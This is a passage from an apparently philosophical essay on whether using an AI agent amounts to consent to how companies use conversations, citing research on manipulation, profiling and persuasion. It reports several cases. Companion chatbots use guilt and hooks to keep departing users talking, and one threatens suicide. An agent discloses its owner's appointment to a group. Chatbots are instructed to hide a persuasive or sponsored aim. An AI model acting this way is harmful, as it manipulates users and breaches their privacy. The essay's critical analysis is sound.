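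The last row is the basis for the paper's claim that these tactics can increase engagement up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because a plain goodbye from the AI gives people nothing to answer. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been easier to keep than people who had their own reason to leave.

The participants' reasons for staying matter more for consent than the extra minute. The hook worked by making people curious, while the more forceful lines made some of them angry enough to argue. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite to Jessie. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after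 15.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated it. Guilt and grabbing made them much more inclined to quit the app, but the hook did not. De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind (*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026), though his participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They may have noticed the manipulation but not minded enough to leave.

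According to WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, Character.AI said it could not comment because it had not reviewed the study, and Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond.

### Later evidence

No other team seems to have repeated the farewell experiment as of early December 2026, but several studies are relevant to it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people about their romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and examined chat excerpts that most of them shared. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". Another participant tried to end the relationship, and the companion threatened to kill itself. The sample is too small to show how common these tactics are, but it does show that companions have used them on people who had decided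 on their own to leave.

People often keep talking as normal to a manipulative chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of responses to manipulative AI, participants offered no resistance in 40.5% of their 1,927 turns. They pointed out a pattern of steering in only 3.2%. Someone who read only their replies would often have thought they were content.

The evidence on flattery is less direct. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned about 400 people to discuss policy or edit emails with one of four versions of the same model. People found the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Making the model more flattering than its default did not improve its ratings. These results give companies a reason not to make their agents blunter, but high ratings don't prove that flattery brings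 people back.

Kirk's trials come closer to measuring that. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. In the first session, people found the eager-acting versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four. Over the same month, those versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting separating from liking. The effects were modest, and nothing like the compulsion of Frankfurt's addict, but they weaken the assumption that people return to an agent because they enjoy it more.

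### When the company prompts the message

xAI's notice stated that anyone who messaged Grok agreed to its terms. Suppose a companion app displays the same notice, more prominently. A woman types that she is going to bed, the companion replies that it has something to tell her, and she writes back to ask what. Under the notice, her question is a fresh agreement to the terms. Her question also gives the company more data, and as Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, points out, developers use conversational data to make companions more engaging. The company can then use what it learns to prompt more messages, and count those as agreement too.

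The result can be absurd. In the farewell experiment, one participant answered Jessie with "You can't stop me," which would have counted as consent under a notice like Grok's.

A message is good evidence of agreement only if it reflects the user's own decision. If the company's software provoked the message, it is partly evidence that the provocation worked. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether designers wrote the lines that provoke these messages into the apps or the models picked them up in training. That affects how much to blame the company, but either way the extra messages are poor evidence of what users accept.

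Tactics that keep a user talking matter most when she is trying to leave for good and leaving is the only way to refuse the terms. If she would have come back the next day anyway, an extra minute of conversation adds almost nothing to the company's case that she consented.

The farewell study covered apps that sell companionship, and Ruth's agent hadn't coaxed her into writing at ten past three; she wrote because she couldn't sleep. But general-purpose agents now face similar accusations. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They cite its models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that it manipulates users and makes them dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). No court has yet ruled on those claims.

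### Resignation and agency

Some people carry on because they think refusing is useless. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this digital resignation in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019). Resigned people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 American adults, Turow and two colleagues found that 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, 65% had come to accept that they had little, and 58% agreed with both statements. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example with jargon and vague reassurances about privacy.

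Like the tenant who puts up with her neighbour's drumming, a resigned user may not think of herself as permitting anything, because she assumes that the company will do as it likes. A free opt-out does little for her if she doesn't believe it works, just as a safe road through the desert would do little for Daisy if nobody had told her about it.

That survey is older than ChatGPT and asked about marketers, so it can't show how many users of AI agents are resigned. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more positive account of why such users stay. The researchers followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users, interviewing them at home or at work and asking them to record examples of their use. Google funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

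The participants mostly said they kept using AI because it made them more capable. A flight attendant had learned to make music, and a father felt better able to judge the specialists treating his autistic son. These gains could outweigh serious failures. A business owner called Rhonda asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It failed ten hours before the meeting, but she never considered giving it up. She credited AI with helping her escape a religious cult.

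On Olsaretti's account, people like Rhonda keep using AI voluntarily, even if leaving would be hard. They are not trapped or worn down, and it would be condescending to tell them that their choice isn't free. The study is therefore good evidence for part of the companies' case. But the participants explained why they used AI, not whether they accepted what companies did with their chats. Many also had serious worries about AI and kept using it anyway. Elsa, an actor in Germany, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about its effects on society.

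Beacock and colleagues also found that people with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains and to use AI for the most sensitive matters. Angela, who was juggling several jobs after losing a parent and growing apart from her friends, called her chatbot her "big sister". She had more to gain from it than most people and would find it harder to leave. Users like her can sincerely value an agent and still find it hard to refuse its terms.

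### Children and people in crisis

Consent also requires competence, and the law limits what children can agree to. American law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. Under the GDPR, when a company relies on consent, children can give it themselves from the age of 16, though countries can lower that age to as low as 13, and France has set it at 15.

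On 13 October 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in California. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, they allege the company took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and used it to train its models. States that sued OpenAI the next day also accuse it of failing to take proper steps to identify which users are children.

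These are only allegations, but they point to a basic weakness in inferring consent from use. A typed message doesn't prove its sender's age, so a company that treats messages as consent may be accepting consent from a ten-year-old. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no way of checking ages even though it said the app was for adults.

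Adults can temporarily lose competence too. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in scripted conversations with a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then rejected each suggestion to seek outside help. The number of refusals it took before a chatbot stopped suggesting help varied widely. Developers have to decide how far to accept a refusal from someone in that state. If they doubt that the refusal is competent, it would be strange to treat the same person's next message as considered agreement to the terms of service.

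Competence depends on the decision being made, and being tired or upset doesn't by itself make someone incompetent. Ruth was worried about her job and short of sleep, but she could describe her problem and ask a sensible question. She could also have answered a question about advertising, though three in the morning would have been a bad time to ask her.

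## How far does consent to a conversation reach?

Suppose Ruth did consent to something when she asked her agent what to take to help her sleep. The company would still have to show that her consent covered each further use of her message, whether to choose ads, train a model, or draw conclusions about her.

### Intention, communication and evidence

In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard imagines telling a friend that he may stay in her summer home while she is away. It isn't clear whether her consent allows him to bring his partner or his dog.

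Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* compares three views of what determines the scope of consent. If scope depends only on intention, the friend may bring the dog as long as Woodard means to allow it, whether or not she tells him. If it depends on successful communication, she must mean to allow it and he must understand that she does. Dougherty rejects both views and argues that scope depends on evidence, so the friend may bring the dog if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting Woodard's permission to include it.

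A change to the example helps show why. Woodard thinks her friend has a golden retriever, but he has a Labrador. She tells him, "Please, bring your dog!" She never meant to allow a Labrador, but surely he may bring his, even if she privately intended to keep Labradors out.

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, states Dougherty's principle in full. It holds that an action falls within the scope of a person's consent if she has given consent and not withdrawn it, and if reading her consent as covering that action is supported both by the evidence the other person already has and by the evidence he would have if he made the inquiries he ought to make.

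This rule helps AI companies because they don't have to know what users are thinking and can strengthen the evidence of consent by writing a clear notice. If Ruth had tapped "yes" under a notice that mentioned her health chats, she would have permitted ads based on them, even if she was picturing only her recipes. But the rule also makes companies responsible for what they could easily find out. The banner is good evidence that Ruth knew about the ads, but poor evidence that she meant her next message to permit them, since she would have sent the same message without the banner. A guest who isn't sure about the dog ought to ask, and the company could have asked Ruth with little effort.

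Ichikawa objects that Dougherty confuses whether someone has consented with whether the other person has checked. Suppose a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether she means to allow a biopsy. By Dougherty's principle, the biopsy is outside her consent, but it can come within her consent if the doctor then learns more about how she speaks. Ichikawa finds it strange that her consent could change when she has done nothing further. He would say that she may have consented all along, and that a doctor who goes ahead without checking treats her carelessly but doesn't assault her. On his view, a company might have the consent of a user like Ben, who read the banner and didn't mind, but it would still have been careless with his rights.

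Woodard mainly objects that the principle is hard to use. A guest has to weigh conventions, past dealings, his host's personality and the consequences of a mistake before he knows what he may do. That is a lot to expect of a guest, but more reasonable for a company that writes the notice itself and can test it on users first.

Manson's essay, *The Scope of Consent*, gives intention a larger role but adds a background of shared expectations. A customer who asks for five red apples doesn't have to rule out rotten ones, or pictures of apples. Anyone who departs from what both sides take for granted ought to say so. A patient who can't bear the touch of anything Scottish should therefore mention it before a blood test, and a company that plans an unexpected use of a conversation should announce it. To apply this rule to an AI agent, we need to know what people take for granted when they talk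 to one.

### The norms of the setting

Helen Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. Tran and colleagues list five features that matter: the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the terms on which it passes between them. If a patient tells her doctor that she can't sleep, the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling her employer would breach the norms of medicine, even though the information is the same and she gave it willingly.

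The theory explains why people can object to one use of their words after freely allowing another. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, because conversations with one don't all belong to the same social setting. When Ruth asked about sleep, it was like asking a pharmacist, but getting help with her letters to the landlord was like asking a favour of a friend who writes well. The company could answer that all of this took place on a free online service, where advertising is normal.

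The sociologist James Rule makes this kind of criticism of the theory in *Contextual Integrity and Its Discontents* (2019). People in the same setting often disagree about its norms, so appealing to the norms may not settle anything. Another common criticism is that the theory favours existing habits and treats new practices as suspect merely because they are new. Nissenbaum accepts a presumption in favour of existing norms, but would allow a new practice to override it by serving the setting's purposes better. That seems the right test for Ruth's agent. People consult it for help, so using her words to improve that help is easier to justify than using them to help a third party sell to her.

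Tran's survey tested the theory on chatbots. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios in which someone passed on their conversations. The researchers varied who received the chats, for what purpose and on what terms. They expected people to be more concerned about an insurance company or a big technology company receiving the chats than a hospital, but found no detectable difference. It also didn't matter whether the purpose was research or personalised advertising, or whether the chats were about health or work.

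People rated scenarios in which they had not been informed about four points less appropriate on a 100-point scale. Ratings were about the same whether people were informed or asked for consent, which supports companies that rely on notice. But notice made an unwelcome practice only slightly less unwelcome. Even when people were asked in advance and a hospital received anonymised chats, the estimated rating was about 41, below the neutral point of 50. People may have seen any sharing as a breach, and so cared little who received the chats.

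### From an answer to an advertisement

Every reasonable speaker expects the company to process her question and answer it. Most would also expect the agent to remember earlier chats once they had seen it do so. Tran's participants averaged 63 out of 100 in their willingness to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalize its answers, compared with 35 for their search history and 17 for their email. Ruth had relied on the agent's memory for months, so her continued use is good evidence that she accepted it. But she accepted it to avoid repeating herself, which doesn't give the company permission to keep what she later deletes or to search it for ways to sell her things.

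It is harder to say whether consent to a conversation covers training. Many users have heard of training, and a person can permit it without knowing which model will learn from her words, just as a biobank donor can permit studies that no one has designed yet. But training on her question doesn't help answer it, so asking the question isn't by itself consent to training. A company has a better case if she knows about training and leaves a free opt-out unused, but that case depends on the opt-out setting, and the messages she sends add little to it.

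Some ads draw only on the current conversation, while others draw on earlier ones. An ad for saucepans beside a recipe is like an ad in a cookery magazine, because the reader can see why it is there and it needs no record of her. An ad for sleeping pills beside the next evening's recipe uses information from a previous conversation. A user of a free service might well expect the first kind, but Ruth had little reason to expect the second before the banner appeared, and even the banner didn't mention her old chats. When Tran and colleagues asked about using chat history to improve product recommendations, the average answer was 47, close to neutral, and opinions varied widely. A company can't infer from such divided opinions that any particular user agrees.

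Suppose Ruth had added "please keep this between us" to her question. Chadha distinguishes limiting what one permits from making the consent itself conditional. He illustrates conditional consent with Aliyah, who tells Beau that he may enter her apartment on Friday if he visits his mother on Wednesday. If he doesn't visit, Aliyah has given him no consent at all. Ruth's request is most naturally read as a limit that lets the company use her words to help her and for nothing else. If the company treats her message as consent to its terms, it can't consistently ignore a limit she states in the same message.

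### What a few remarks reveal

To see how profiling works, suppose Ruth's history contains four ordinary remarks:

1. In April she asks for a letter asking her landlord to accept the rent on the 28th, when she gets paid. She probably has a monthly salary and few savings.
2. In June she wants to halve a lasagne recipe so that she isn't eating it all week. She probably lives alone, so there is no second income.
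3. In August she complains that her sister never takes a turn looking after their mother. She has duties that would make it hard to move away for work.
4. In November she can't sleep because her employer has announced redundancies. She may soon lose her salary, and she is frightened.

Together the remarks suggest a woman close to financial trouble, which would interest a company that sells expensive loans. She never said she was, and she made each remark for a different reason. The conclusion could also be wrong, since she may have savings she prefers not to touch.

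Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could cheaply infer personal details from people's writing. GPT-4's first guesses about Reddit users' location, age, income and other traits were about 85% accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a writer mentions waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model works out the city.

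More recent work uses real chat histories. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had donated them for research. They removed messages in which people stated things such as their age, gender or religion, then had an openly available model, Llama 3.3, guess three traits from the rest. They scored it from 0 to 1, with points lost for both wrong guesses and missed cases:

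| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

It needed only the first 5% of a person's messages for at least half of those whose gender it settled on correctly. The result for country is less impressive than it looks, because Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names.

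The mistakes followed a pattern, with the model tending to classify people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as Americans. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Profiling can therefore harm a user either by revealing to the company something true that she kept to herself or by leading it to treat her as someone she isn't.

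Zaman and Garimella also compared chats with the search and viewing histories of 212 of the Indian participants. Chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, though the score for voting was only 0.52. Google or YouTube searches were better for gender, religion and income. These results give some support to Meta's description of chats as one more signal among many, at least for traits like these.

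Models can also infer details about mental health from hints. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 74.6% of mental health attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.3%. The model did slightly better on demographic facts because people tend to state those outright. According to *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), earlier research found that language models could predict personality from social media posts roughly as well as software built for the purpose.

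Some users do expect an agent to draw conclusions about them. *AI and My Values* mentions people asking a chatbot to "roast me based on my chat history", a request that assumes it has learned something about them. In the study, 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month and then examined what a model had inferred about them, and 13 left convinced that AI can understand human values. But one participant had complained of being "so bored" at work on election day, and the model inferred that they hadn't voted. A person making that complaint could hardly expect a company to treat it as a record of whether they voted.

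### Hearing a fact and deriving another

Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019) that people can keep a right to privacy over facts they have revealed without meaning to. If so, Ruth could tell the company about her rent, her lasagne and her sleep and still have a right to privacy over the conclusion that she is close to financial trouble.

One reply is that people don't need permission to draw inferences about each other. If a friend notices that Ruth has stopped drinking and guesses that she is pregnant, he doesn't wrong her by guessing. And if she has no right against such inferences, there is no right for her consent to waive. An agent also has to make inferences to be useful, since it can't answer a frightened person well without noticing that she is frightened.

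The reply is right about making a guess but doesn't cover what companies then do with it. The friend would wrong Ruth if he wrote his guess in a file and let advertisers use it to reach her. By asking for help, she permits the agent to infer that she is anxious and answer gently, but her request doesn't permit the company to store "anxious" as a trait and use it to choose ads.

European law comes close to this position for sensitive facts. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even when the medicines need no prescription and the customer may be buying for someone else. The court also held, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*,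 that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company in Lyon that inferred an anxiety disorder from Ruth's chats would therefore generally need her explicit consent, even if the inference was wrong.

Zaman and Garimella, relying on the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, write that European law offers "virtually no protection" against inferred data. Given these rulings, that claim is too strong for inferences about health or sexual orientation, though it is closer to the truth for others. Financial trouble, for example, isn't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the company could infer it and claim a legitimate interest. The company would still have to meet the balancing test, and Ruth would still have the right to object to direct marketing.

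### When the agent acts

The limits of consent are harder to draw when an agent does things as well as answering. Suppose Ruth types one sentence asking her agent to book a doctor's appointment. The agent checks her calendar, sends her postcode to a map service, compares clinics and fills in a form on a booking site, giving "insomnia, work stress" as the reason for the visit. Several companies now hold information about her, and the agent may also have accepted the booking site's terms on her behalf.

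*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed AI agents. A single instruction can start a long chain of actions that depend on one another, and each step makes it harder to trace who was responsible. Different firms may run the model, the tools and the services it calls. A person supervising the agent may see only the final result, while another company controls the records of what happened along the way. Fuller records would help, but they would also contain intimate details.

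The law has long dealt with human agents who must fill gaps in their instructions. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, an agent may do what is necessary or incidental to the task, as he reasonably understands his principal's wishes. This is close to Dougherty's evidential test, and it gives sensible answers in Ruth's case. Ruth permitted her agent to tell the clinic why she wanted an appointment. The map service needed her postcode but not her symptoms. Sharing her details with advertisers is not part of making an appointment, so an assistant who knew the booking site did this would check with her first.

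People often give an agent far more access than any one task requires, which makes the problem worse. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, describe Liv, an agent that Borges built and introduced to his friends on WhatsApp and Signal. When he remarked that it had organised lunches by itself, Liv replied that he had given it a credit card and access to his email, and "the rest was natural consequence". Another time, a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, and Liv told the whole group that Borges had a family call at eleven that night. Borges had let Liv read his calendar, but people who give an assistant that access don't usually expect it to share their appointments with others.

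### People who never joined the conversation

Ruth's agent also has a good deal of information about her sister, who may never have used it. People often mention others when they ask for help. Zaman and Garimella classified about 17,000 of the donated messages under family life and relationships.

Ruth shouldn't need her sister's permission to talk about her, since people often have to discuss their families to get advice from friends or therapists. But Ruth can't waive her sister's claims against the company. Similarly, European law generally exempts private individuals who use data for purely personal purposes, but not the companies whose services they use to do so. So even if Ruth consented to everything, the company would need a separate legal basis for using what she told it about her sister.

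In a group chat, the other people at least know the agent is there. Borges added Liv to nine groups with about 15 to 20 people in total, and first asked some of them if they were comfortable with this. One friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv didn't react. She had agreed to Liv's presence, but nobody had told her that the agent could keep messages and pictures in a memory that only Borges controlled. Borges and Gill conclude that agreeing to have an agent in the group is "categorically distinct" from agreeing to let it process what people write there.

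They have a good point but overstate it. An agent can't take part in a chat without reading it, so anyone who welcomes it accepts some processing. But the mother hadn't agreed to let the agent store the picture for later use. Other designs are possible. According to Borges and Gill, when OpenAI brought ChatGPT into group chats, it kept personal memory out of them and created no new memories from them.

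The evidence comes from friends of one man, who sells a service based on Liv. Twelve of them filled in a questionnaire, and the study didn't include people who had left the groups or declined to join. Its most convincing evidence may be a mistake the researchers report making. They asked group members to consent to a survey, then realised that this didn't cover analysing their messages. They went back to all 13 people whose messages they wanted to use, and all 13 agreed. They also showed the mother the passages about her, translated into Portuguese, and she approved them. AI companies have far more people to ask, and often can't reach those whom their users only mention.

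People can also use private messages to train an imitation of someone. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitates one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues tried to tell the two apart in 20 short games and picked the real person 13 times, which is not reliably better than guessing. The researcher could agree to the imitation, but a chat involves at least one other person. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now connect to people's message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such release was made on behalf of the users' correspondents, who had never agreed to it.

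## Can people consent to being persuaded by an AI agent?

An AI company that uses someone's words to help her might also use them to change her mind. If she chose to talk to the agent and it gives its reasons openly, it ordinarily doesn't need her permission to persuade her.

Manipulation usually seems to wrong people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a common distinction between manipulation, which influences someone without her full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that she authentically endorses her new beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation makes consent invalid, but disagree about which kinds of influence are manipulative. A company that wants to rely on consent needs to know which kinds of influence require permission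 and whether anyone can give it.

### Three definitions and one reply

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers an agent that secretly favours a sponsor's products. But nagging and guilt trips also seem manipulative, even though their targets usually know what is happening.

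Robert Noggle defines manipulation in terms of mistakes. In 1996 he wrote that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by giving the person a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. In his 2025 version, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Giving in against one's better judgement counts as a mistake, so the definition can include nagging.

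Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, proposed in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He has since doubted that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one would be enough for a legal right against the forms that governments should regulate.

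Suppose Ruth asks her agent whether a sleep app is worth $60 a year, and it replies: "This app is a sponsor, and my job is to sell it to you. Picture yourself awake again at 3 a.m. tomorrow, then sitting in front of your boss, too tired to speak, while he decides who to lay off. The discount ends tonight."

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would probably not call this manipulation, because the agent has hidden nothing. Sunstein probably would, because the reply frightens and hurries her instead of helping her think about whether the app works. For Noggle, it depends on whether her fear fits her situation. It does if poor sleep really threatens her job and the app would help. If the app does very little, the reply has frightened her into a mistake.

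An agent could also manipulate her using only sound arguments. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* discusses persuaders who argue soundly for something they believe but deliberately withhold relevant evidence. The agent might list the app's real merits without mentioning a free app that works just as well.

Even without settling the definition, we can follow the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion to identify the feature of an influence that people object to, then ask whether that feature is a problem. People object to the fear and the deadline in the sales pitch, and to the omission in the one-sided list. Any permission Ruth gave would have to cover those features, and permission to "show more relevant ads" doesn't.

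### How far a conversation can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The models argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

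Much of this influence looked like the kind that needs no permission, since the models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. This worked better than storytelling or appeals to people's moral values. But the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 factual claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate.

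People seem to have been persuaded by the number of claims rather than by the falsehoods among them. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. Someone who agrees to hear the evidence for a policy hasn't agreed to hear 22 claims, six or seven of them wrong, faster than she can check them. On the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, this could be manipulation if whoever ran the model didn't care whether it gave her good reasons, even if nobody meant to mislead her.

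There is only fairly weak evidence that knowing about a person makes an agent much more persuasive. In Hackenburg's experiments, giving models information about participants made them more persuasive by less than half a point on average.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate American social and political issues online against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. Leaving aside ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent without them 64.4% of the time. The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them. They withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected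 difference still favours GPT-4 with the facts, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

So Ruth's company might not gain much persuasive power by profiling her. But both experiments were about politics and mostly used a few survey answers, whereas her agent can draw on eight months of her worries.

An agent can also affect people without changing what they decide. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people chat for three minutes with an agent raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The agent used one of eight styles, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and rational or emotional appeals. People then chose how much of a virtual €10 to give. Donations did not differ significantly across the styles. People gave slightly more to pessimistic agents, but the difference was only borderline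 significant.

The pessimistic agents made people feel worse, and people found them less trustworthy and less competent. The researchers suggest that such agents exploit low moods to make people comply, but the donation results don't support a claim that strong. The study also had no comparison group without an agent, so it can't show whether talking to one increased donations. The effect on mood still matters for consent, because someone who agrees to hear a charity's appeal may not have agreed to be made to feel worse.

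### Does telling people make a difference?

To consent to persuasion, people have to know that someone is trying to persuade them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Knowing this seems to have little effect on how much people change their minds.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

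Labels can matter more for pictures than for arguments, which can be good whoever wrote them. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels made people less likely to believe claims implied by AI-generated images. That makes sense, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more informative notice. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

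| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| An AI label | 13.1 points |
| An AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned almost nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Those who had read the chatbot's instructions argued back more and rated it as more manipulative. Because the instructions revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to hide the aim all at once, the researchers can't tell which of these people reacted to.

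To work out how many people changed sides from an average shift, we have to assume where they started. Suppose 1,000 people's views are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with ten people per point. If a conversation moves everyone near the middle up by 12.6 points, the 126 people who started between 37.4 and 50 will cross the midpoint. With the notice, the shift is 6.3 points and only 63 will cross, so the notice would stop 63 people from changing sides. If opinions instead follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 236 people would cross without the notice and 124 with it, a difference of 112. If most people hold strong views for or against, far fewer would cross with or without the notice.

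These results show that people care what an agent is trying to do. A company that hides its agent's persuasive aim, knowing that disclosure would halve the effect, comes close to the concealment that Millum and Bromwich think invalidates consent. But the people who had read the instructions still moved by 6.3 points. Since nobody had hidden the aim from them, they have little ground for complaint unless the facts they heard were false.

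### Sponsored answers

Advertising gives companies a reason to persuade their users. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey from April 2025 in which 56.3% of 48 people expected ads in chatbots' replies within a year, but only 4.2% rated such ads as acceptable.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a sponsor influences the reply itself. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or an AI agent. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

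| How the sponsored books appeared | People who chose one | People who noticed bias and which books it favoured* |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in an AI agent's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted by an AI agent | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoted by an AI agent, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Promoted by an AI agent with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

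*An average score for how accurately people identified the promoted books, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Out of every thousand readers, 388 more chose a sponsored book when the agent promoted it than when it appeared near the top of a search page. Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the agent promoted books openly but without labels, and 14.6% did when the agent hid its intent.

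The labels made no significant difference to people's choices. A company could argue that these readers consented to the promotion, because they knew about it and chose the books anyway. It could add that people seemed fairly happy with their choices. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people the agent had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep the book. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups where the agent had promoted books.

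That argument has some force, particularly since the sponsored books were no worse than the rest and little was at stake. But the share fell just as far among people who had seen the warning and the labels, which suggests that many hadn't taken them in. Only about a third of participants had wanted the book more than the dollar to begin with, so a fall of five points is roughly one in seven of that group.

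Sponsored products can also be worse than the alternatives. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier tests in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle instruction from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. It found that users could defeat this steering with a short request for a table. However, someone who doesn't suspect steering has no particular reason to ask for one.

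OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, so these experiments don't describe its current ads. But they do show that if a company let sponsors influence its answers, a user might notice very little, and her next message would be little evidence of whether she accepted that influence.

### The hypnotist, the coach and the magician

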